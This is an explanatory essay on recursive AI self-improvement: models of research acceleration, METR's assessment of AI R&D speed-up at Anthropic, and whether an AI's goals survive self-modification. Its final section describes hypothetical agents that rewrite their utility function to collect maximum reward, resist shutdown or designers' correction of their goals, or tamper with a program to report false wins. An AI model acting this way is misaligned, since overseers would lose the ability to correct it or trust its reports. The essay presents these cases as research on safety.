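One company's figures could also leave out part of the loop. In Burtsev's model, gains can amplify themselves across the whole field even if they do not within any single laboratory. Suppose each gain of 1 in research ability at one of two laboratories leads to a further gain of 0.7 there and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain acceleration alone, but across the two, each gain of 1 leads to a further gain of 1.1.

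### More AI researchers, or better ones

Adding up research effort in this way treats quantity as a substitute for quality. Tadepalli points out that, on the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, so he separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does per chip on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

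AI must both learn to do more tasks and become more efficient, because neither is enough alone. Suppose AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks almost instantly, but people must do the rest and no other work can replace it. If the laboratory moves its whole staff to the remaining tenth, it can get at most ten times as much done as before. If AI instead learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the laboratory has to spread the same AI labour over more work. In Tadepalli's view, an explosion requires each kind of progress to outpace the rising difficulty of research, so whether one happens depends on the slower of the two.

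His estimate for efficiency is 1.07, where anything above 1 is enough. For capability, he uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. His estimate for capability is 3.45, well above 1.

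Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He stresses that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the lowest efficiency growth, while 85% of the fifth with the highest growth had one.

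The capability estimate is probably less reliable than it looks. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. But a decision about which experiment to run may take a person ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a day of programming. He also leaves out the computing power that experiments and training need, so his simulations don't test whether a shortage would stop the process.

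Tadepalli's result is consistent with the finding that AI's contribution is below the threshold, because a loop that is too weak today could become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's effect on research is strong enough now, while Tadepalli asks where recent trends would lead if they continued until people did very little of the work.

### Waiting for experiments

A million AI researchers would have many more ideas than their company had chips to test. How much this slows them depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. They might design better experiments, run smaller ones or predict which would fail. If they can't, most will spend their time waiting for chips.

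Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, or how readily a company replaces one input with another when relative prices change. If it is above 1, AI labour can largely make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as AI improved. In that case people could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

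They got opposite answers from two models. In the first, they counted raw computing power. As chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, companies bought far more of them per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. In the second, they counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest AI models. Because those AI models kept growing, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

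The data can't show which is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and many of the wages are estimated from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much computing as its final training runs. The two sources may define research differently. But assuming a constant third also keeps the number of large experiments fixed in the second model, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make that model's estimate badly wrong.

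Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. This helps if results from small models carry over to full-sized ones. If a model a thousandth of the full size is enough, a company can run a thousand experiments with the compute of one full-sized run. But it does not help with experiments that need a full-sized run, since a run that uses half of a company's chips for a month still uses half of them after the algorithm improves.

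Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold. This suggests that small experiments can miss some of the most valuable improvements, and that those improvements may be worth little without more chips. They also suggest that the difference may have arisen because researchers expected to have more computing power each year and looked for methods that would use it. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems would have more reason to look for methods that work well on a small scale.

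### Human judgement and data

If AI does the routine parts of research but people still have to choose the direction, people's time becomes the bottleneck. METR compared how well AI agents and people could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The people's work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agent's first improvements were cheap, but its progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. It seems to have run out of easy ideas and been unable to find harder ones.

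The result comes from a single agent run on one problem, and a better model might reach ideas that this one couldn't. There is also some evidence that AI's judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers, Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and a model tested in April 2026 did better 64% of the time. This improvement would ease the bottleneck if it extends to larger decisions, such as which line of research to pursue for a year.

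A shortage of data could also hold AI back. One researcher cited by Cunningham and colleagues argues that most progress in algorithms has really been progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. A company can remove the worst text only once, so that gain may not be repeatable. Data for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, may be easier to produce because AI can help design the tasks and tests. Another study found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less serious.

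### Narrow gains and short spurts

Tasks that are hard to check could limit what an intelligence explosion produces without stopping it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the self-improvement loop to continue. AI might therefore keep getting better at programming and mathematics while improving slowly at work with no clear test of success.

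Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount to AI's skill at improving algorithms, while its skill at running a business rises by eight points with the first doubling and half as much with each later doubling. The doublings could come faster and faster, but its business skill would never rise by more than 16 points in total. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited computing power might not make current systems good at tasks where nobody has a reliable way to score the results.

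A narrow explosion could still be dangerous, since AI might become much better at finding security flaws while remaining mediocre at other tasks. Progress could also spread to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

Acceleration may also end because AI has improved only one part of the system. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's training had little room to save more because it improved a single operation. Other parts can improve only a little themselves. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, improving it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues consider such temporary accelerations, or "growth spurts," likely. A company could mistake a growth spurt for the start of an explosion or, once it ended, conclude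 too soon that no explosion was possible.

Money can relieve some of these bottlenecks, though more slowly than software can. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and the chips make better AI possible. Cunningham and colleagues show that this kind of loop could sustain acceleration even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone. This loop also depends on construction and public consent. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

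### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to expect an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he examines the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. This requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to cause a break in human history. He argues that the claim's defenders have not adequately supported their assumptions about growth.

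One of the claims he criticizes is Bostrom's expectation that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, will fall as the system improves. Bostrom bases this partly on past progress in hardware and software, which he takes to suggest that intelligence doubles every 18 months. If constant effort produces those doublings, recalcitrance must halve each time. Once the system supplies the effort itself, effort doubles whenever intelligence does, so the rate of growth rises fourfold with each doubling. This is dA/dt = kA^r with r = 2. If the system begins with as much effort as people had been supplying, the curve has a vertical asymptote after about 26 months.

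According to an online summary of his paper, Thorstad replies that intelligence has not grown like this. Over the past fifty years, hardware has improved enormously, but each further improvement has brought a smaller gain in intelligence, so recalcitrance seems to have been rising. If constant effort raises intelligence by the same amount each year, a system that supplies its own effort grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. If the yearly gains are shrinking, its growth is slower than exponential.

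But this reply depends on how one measures intelligence. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, which are logarithms of a player's strength. If a program gains 400 rating points every decade, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially, becoming ten times better each decade. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence. So Thorstad's evidence shows that Bostrom can't simply assume intelligence has been doubling along with hardware, but it doesn't show that self-improvement must slow down.

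Eth, Davidson and Houlden partly avoid this problem by measuring the cost of AI research labour, not intelligence. They answer Thorstad more directly than Bostrom's argument did, because they allow for ideas getting harder to find and try to measure how much harder. But their estimates are uncertain and close to the threshold, so Thorstad's complaint about weak support still has some force.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts part of philosophers' recent criticism of the hypothesis. It concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety. Such a change would not require self-sustaining acceleration. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and then never sped it up again, each year would still bring ten years of progress at the human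 pace.

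## How much does AI speed up AI research now?

AI research may be moving twice as fast as before at one laboratory, but it isn't moving ten times faster yet. METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that the company's models were probably improving at about double their earlier pace. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they once did, and in informal polls its staff have estimated their own gain from AI at around twelvefold. All three numbers could be roughly right, because they measure different things.

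Claims about AI's contribution are usually about one of four things: how much code AI writes, how much more one researcher gets done, how quickly the whole laboratory's models improve, and how much work AI does without human help. The pace of model improvement matters most for the worry about lost time because it determines how soon people face a more capable model, but it is hard to measure from outside the laboratory.

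### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic reports that each of its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines measures the quantity of code but not its quality.

Even if the code is good, a large speedup in coding can produce only a small speedup in AI progress. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of their time on code, and AI makes that part eight times as fast. The same work now takes 65% as long, so the researcher gets about 1.5 times as much done. But research also requires experiments, which need chips. If labour and experiments matter equally, so that four times as much of either one doubles the rate at which algorithms improve, then 1.5 times the labour makes algorithms improve only about 1.2 times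 as fast. Models also get better because companies keep training them with more computing power. If algorithms used to account for half of all progress, the laboratory's models now improve about 1.1 times as fast as they did.

This example assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work, in which case their code output would also rise only 1.5-fold, not eightfold. An eightfold rise means that people are choosing to produce far more code, which suggests that they find it useful. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from this that the true gain is substantial. He finds that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double one researcher's output in all the standard economic models he tried. In a simple model of this kind, output is proportional to code to the power 0.4 times other work to the power 0.6. Eight times the code with the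 same amount of other work then gives 8^0.4, or about 2.3, times the output.

Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with him and that only Claude has checked his mathematics. The assumption about quality is probably the weakest part. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench's tests. Anthropic counts only code that it merged, but it may now merge code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

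The following table applies the same assumptions about experiments and computing power to other gains in a researcher's output.

| One researcher's output | Rate at which algorithms improve | Rate at which the laboratory's models improve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |

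Different assumptions would change every row. But doubling a laboratory's pace takes much more than doubling what its researchers can do, unless algorithms account for nearly all progress and experiments hardly matter.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training computation, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, staffing data and internal survey results. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Its staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and the company withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access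 to their models.

The main published result uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By this measure, the company made as much progress in the past year as in the previous two.

Overall, most of the METR staff who worked on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They had reason to expect a smaller increase, because progress normally gets harder and has depended heavily on adding computing power. Doubling the rate without faster growth in computing power would require a remarkable increase in something else.

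The confidence interval applies to one way of analysing the benchmarks. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that other ways give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. One possible explanation is that Anthropic has accelerated more than its rivals. Another is that its earlier pace was unusually slow, which METR lists among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. Part of the doubling could then be Anthropic catching up. For example, if Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 19, the company has accelerated 1.9-fold, but if a more typical developer used to gain 13.5, 19 points is only 1.4 times the usual earlier pace.

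The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR knew three of these as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that their training ended in July, August–September and September–October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

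### Is AI the cause?

A laboratory can speed up for reasons other than AI, such as buying more chips, hiring better people or happening on a good idea. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

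If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Using the estimate of 1.4 instead of 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3. Either would be real feedback from AI to AI research, and so recursive self-improvement in the inclusive sense, but the two would leave people with rather different amounts of time.

The claim that AI caused the acceleration is harder to assess than the acceleration itself, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for the claim from the public version. METR did publish that its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. This is weak evidence, since staff who used AI constantly during a period of fast progress would probably give it much of the credit whether or not AI was responsible.

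METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stall a loop, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments. It saw no evidence of one that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. A bottleneck could still appear later, particularly if progress at twice the speed uses up the easier ideas in half the time.

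The estimate may be too high because the index consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so progress on messier work may be slower. Or it may be too low, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model could do in practice.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

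METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any information that was not already public, and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing parts. Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but let METR publish its main conclusions.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and might help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He said he agrees with many of METR's conclusions, although he thinks it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding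 up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

The defence is reasonable, because a detailed account of which research tasks benefit most from AI would help a competitor. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it an interest in how investors, regulators and rivals saw its pace of progress. It's unclear whether it would gain more from appearing fast or slow, since fast progress may attract buyers but alarm governments.

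Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. It may better support METR's confidence that something has changed, but METR also writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Readers who trust METR's judgement have good reason to believe in a marked acceleration, but anyone who wants to verify it has to rely on the benchmark results, which are compatible with anything from a slight speed-up to almost a tripling.

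Anthropic's earlier reports show why even an incomplete outside check is useful. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have given readers a better idea than "less than two".

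In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said in the review that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

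METR had been harsher in May, when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of staff. METR objected that the survey was small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR still accepted the conclusion, but because of other evidence, including its own tests. Six months later, the possibility of such a speedup was the main subject of METR's investigation.

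### Are researchers really ten times as productive?

Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double the gain staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Both numbers come from informal Slack polls, which METR regards as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the company as a whole.

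*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made similar complaints about an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Redwood wanted to know what Anthropic had asked and how long people had spent answering. It prefers to ask about "serial labor acceleration", roughly how many times faster people would have to work without AI to get the same amount done.

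The wording matters because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a model takes ten minutes to make a chart that would take someone two days by hand. That person might report an enormous gain in speed. But without AI they would have done without the chart, so the gain in useful work is much smaller. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked people how much more value they produced because of AI tools, and how much money they would accept to give the tools up. Such questions at least separate the value of the work from the time it would have taken without AI.

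In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backward from the doubled pace to the gain that researchers must have had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version.

1. Progress comes partly from more computing power, which has not started growing faster. For overall progress to double, the growth of everything else must more than double, to perhaps 2.5 or 3 times its old rate. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
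2. Better algorithms come from both labour and experiments. If the two are about equally important, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, which gives between 4 and 9.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster. To keep the new pace, the gain in labour has to keep growing, so by now it may have reached about 10.

Cotra compares the speedup to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. This would usually be a bigger speedup than turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

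The close agreement with the staff's twelvefold estimate is less impressive than it looks, because each step relies on a rough assumption and the result changes a good deal with the starting point. If AI had raised the laboratory's pace to only 1.3 times its old rate, and algorithms accounted for half of progress, algorithms would have to improve 1.6 times as fast. The gain in labour would then be about 2.6-fold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra herself says the figure could plausibly be substantially more or less than 10.

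If researchers really had become ten times as productive over the 16 ECI points that Cunningham and colleagues studied, the gain would be about 15% per point, which is roughly their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. But the internal models presumably score more than 16 points above the starting model, so the gain per point would be lower.

### How much does AI do by itself?

Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by doing whole pieces of it alone. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's view, AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. METR saw some signs, though, that autonomous contributions will matter more soon.

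Anthropic uses its R&D Automation Index to try to track how much AI speeds up AI research. The company grades its AI research work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does the work fully autonomously. At AL4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level request while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude reached AL4 for 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did not work fully autonomously in any area.

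How much AI speeds up research depends on more than the share of work it leads. If AI leads 26% of a laboratory's tasks and does nothing else, and supervising a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, the staff can get through about 1.3 times as many tasks. AI's collaboration on the other tasks might well add more than that. The grades are also uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to assign them, and the company acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI's work.

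Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, which notes that nobody has audited the company's numbers. The test shows that models have become far better at this kind of engineering, but it does not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. Engineers have already optimized the code that a company uses for its largest runs, so it has less room for improvement, as AlphaEvolve's saving of 1% on Gemini's training suggests.

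In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and decide what to study. The news site Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A system that needs that much help can still save a lot of time, but a company could not leave it to run a project. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

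A small outside test gives some idea of what is missing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors, who knew the questions well, rejected both of the agents' papers. Repeating one of the two cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

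Two papers is a small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may be hard to please. Both companies have also released stronger models since. Still, the result fits what METR heard at Anthropic. The agents could build and run what a project required, but they couldn't reliably turn it into research that experts accepted.

Anthropic thinks a lack of research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing, might matter less than it seems. According to The Decoder, the company said in its June essay that it was unclear whether today's training methods can give a model good taste. But it also argued that big conceptual advances come years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental work of the kind Claude now does well. If so, a laboratory could speed up its research a good deal while people still chose the direction. It would eventually have to wait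 for their choices, but nobody has measured how soon.

### Will the pace keep rising?

Cotra's article is subtitled "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She reasons that better models will speed up researchers further, so they will produce still better models sooner.

Simple arithmetic shows how a single doubling could lead there. Suppose that Anthropic made two years of progress at the old pace in the past year, and that each further two years' worth doubles its pace again. The next two years' worth then takes six months and each later one half as long as the last, so the total never exceeds a year. More generally, if the pace rises by a factor *a* with each stage, and the first stage took a year, all the remaining stages together take

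1 / (a − 1) years

This makes the forecast very sensitive to the measurement. The remaining time is about 13 months with METR's estimate of 1.9, two and a half years with the estimate of 1.4 that includes other laboratories, and ten years with 1.1, the lowest estimate from METR's benchmark data.

The formula also assumes that the past year's gain will repeat, which is doubtful. If AI caused little of the acceleration in late 2025, as METR thinks possible, then part of the rise came from something else that may not happen again. Ideas also get harder to find, so researchers need more and more help from AI just to keep progress at its present rate, as Cotra acknowledges. And the stages can't shrink forever, because every generation of models takes some minimum time. Anthropic finished training three models within about four months, which suggests that its cycle is already short. But the work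 on them probably overlapped, and nobody outside the company knows how much each model helped with the next.

An AI could also become superintelligent before these limits took effect, even if none of them were ever overcome. Ten or twenty years' worth of progress at the old rate would be a lot to make in two years. The objections therefore justify rejecting the precise date but not dismissing the concern.

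Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated a different measurement, Anthropic's automation index, and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might have almost fully automated it by the end of that year. A laboratory hands over the easiest work first, so the trend may slow, even though a jump from under 1% to 26% in six months looks like the steep part of a curve. The remaining work includes the decisions that the agents in Kirgis's test got wrong.

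According to the magazine *Exame*, a September 2026 paper says that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. This is later than Cotra's extrapolation, but it would still leave governments less than two years to prepare. The paper's more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Because the group includes both prominent critics of the industry and senior people at companies that stand to gain from the technology, the forecast is harder to dismiss as alarmism or advertising, though their agreement doesn't make the extrapolations more reliable.

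The writer Ramez Naam argued the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), before METR published its assessment. In his reading, AI's results on real research tasks from OpenAI had stayed flat. That would count against an explosion, since such tasks should show how useful AI is in a laboratory better than a general benchmark does.

METR's findings weaken Naam's case but don't refute it. They cover a different company, include models he could not have known about, and show faster progress on clearly specified tasks. A model might improve quickly at those while hardly improving at the less clearly defined tasks that make up much of research. Anthropic would then have more and more excellent engineering but the same shortage of good judgement, and its pace would probably level off at some multiple of the old one.

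Newer data could distinguish a lasting doubling from the start of runaway acceleration. If a laboratory has moved to a steady faster pace, its index will keep rising at about twice the old rate through 2027. If the gains compound, the rate should climb to perhaps three or four times the old one within a year, without a matching increase in chips or staff. METR has seen hints of a further rise in some of Anthropic's internal figures, but it can't publish them.

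## Would an AI's aims survive its own rewriting, and would it choose to be rewritten?

If AI development speeds up, there will be more generations of models in the same time, and a model's aims could change with each one. Suppose a model does what its developers want, and it does most of the work on the next model. Whether the next model also does what they want depends partly on whether the first tries to pass on its aims and whether it can.

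### Why most goals favour both improvement and stability

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the classic argument that it would try. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them.

One of these is a drive to improve. A system that plays chess will win more games if it gets better at planning, and a system that makes paper clips will make more of them. Almost any goal gives a system some reason to become more capable, even if nobody asked it to.

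Another drive is to keep its present goal. Suppose the chess system could turn itself into a stamp collector. The stamp collector might be content, but it would stop trying to win at chess. The system decides while it still has its old goal, and judged by that goal, the change is bad.

These two drives conflict when a system can't predict whether a change that makes it more capable will also change its goal. Much of the later work is about this conflict.

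### Trusting a successor's proofs

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the strictest version of the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. According to the *tiling agents* entry on the discussion site LessWrong, an agent "tiles" if it creates a similar or slightly better version of itself, which does the same in turn, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

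The agent in their paper acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal. Suppose it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms but thinks faster. The agent can't check every proof the successor will ever find, because if it could, it wouldn't need the successor. So it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Write □P for "the axioms prove P", where P is any statement. Löb's theorem then says:

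if the axioms prove (□P → P), they also prove P

Let P be the statement "this reactor is safe". An agent that trusted all its successor's proofs would have to prove □P → P, meaning that if the successor proves the reactor safe, it is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent could then prove that the reactor is safe without knowing anything about reactors. It could prove that the reactor is unsafe in the same way, so its proofs would be worthless. A consistent agent can therefore prove □P → P only for statements it can already prove, which doesn't help it trust its successor's new discoveries.

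The agent can still trust a successor that uses weaker axioms. Its designers might start with some basic axioms, add the axiom that everything provable from them is true, and repeat this until they have a hundred levels. An agent at the top level can approve a successor one level down. But each successor can prove less than its parent, and after a hundred rewrites the last one can't approve any successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, though they thought these only partly solved the underlying problem.

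The obstacle matters less for agents that don't demand proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. But Armstrong did not show that such agents would keep their goals. The paper sketches some first results of that kind, for agents that maximise expected utility and follow the plan they would have chosen before learning about their situation.

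AI companies don't prove that their next model will behave well, and neither do the models that help build it. Löb's theorem therefore isn't a barrier to recursive self-improvement as it happens now. But without proof, each new model carries some risk of error, and even small risks add up over many generations of models.

### When a rational agent leaves its goals alone

Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent judges a change to itself by its current goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) showed that an agent can choose perfectly by its own standard without doing this.

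In their model, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other sets how the agent will behave next, by changing either its policy (the rule that picks its actions) or its utility function. At each step the agent gets a utility between 0 and 1. Later steps count for less, by a factor γ per step, so the most that an agent can expect in total is

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, the maximum is 10.

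Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens on the board. Suppose the agent expects an average utility of 0.6 per step if it keeps playing properly, for a total of 6. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it values the future.

A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have by then. Every moment after the command would score 1, for a total of 10, so the agent types the command. It then has no reason to play well. Everitt and colleagues regard this as the most troublesome failure because the agent might care only about surviving to keep receiving its score, which would make it hard to switch off, though it might also not care about being switched off.

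An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present utility function but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now, however it modifies itself. It expects 6 with or without the command, so it is indifferent and might type the command by accident. Designers can easily build such an agent if they think of it as standing outside the world it acts on, like a rover that doesn't predict that hitting a rock could damage its own computer.

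A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and also predicts how the changed agent would behave. The value of an action is then

Q = E[u + γV′]

Here u is the utility of the next step and V′ is the value of everything the changed agent would do afterward, both measured by the agent's standard before the change. If the changed agent would play random moves and earn 0.1 per step, the command is worth about 1 in total, and the agent rejects it.

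| Agent | Goal it judges the future by | Behaviour it predicts after a change | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either the old or the new | Seeks it | Cares only about survival |
| Ignorant | The present one | The old | Indifferent | Damages itself |
| Realistic | The present one | The new | Makes only harmless changes | Resists correction |

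The main theorem is that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later changes into will act just as well, as judged by the original utility function, in every situation that actually arises. The agent can still rewrite its code to run faster, and its designers don't have to penalise self-modification to prevent the dangerous kind. An earlier result had shown only that at least one optimal policy is safe. This theorem covers all optimal policies, which makes it more useful for safety.

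Everitt and colleagues point out that the realistic agent has problems too. If the designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the function. If it is supposed to learn its goal gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to report wins that never happened, because this changes the agent's evidence, not its goal.

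The result holds only if the agent knows exactly what each change will do. This is easy in the chess example, where the new utility function is a single number. But an AI that helps train a neural network changes billions of weights and can't tell directly how this affects the network's aims. So the theorem gives a reason why a goal-directed AI might want its goals to survive, but evidence that it could make them survive has to come from experiments.

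### What happens to agents that update themselves

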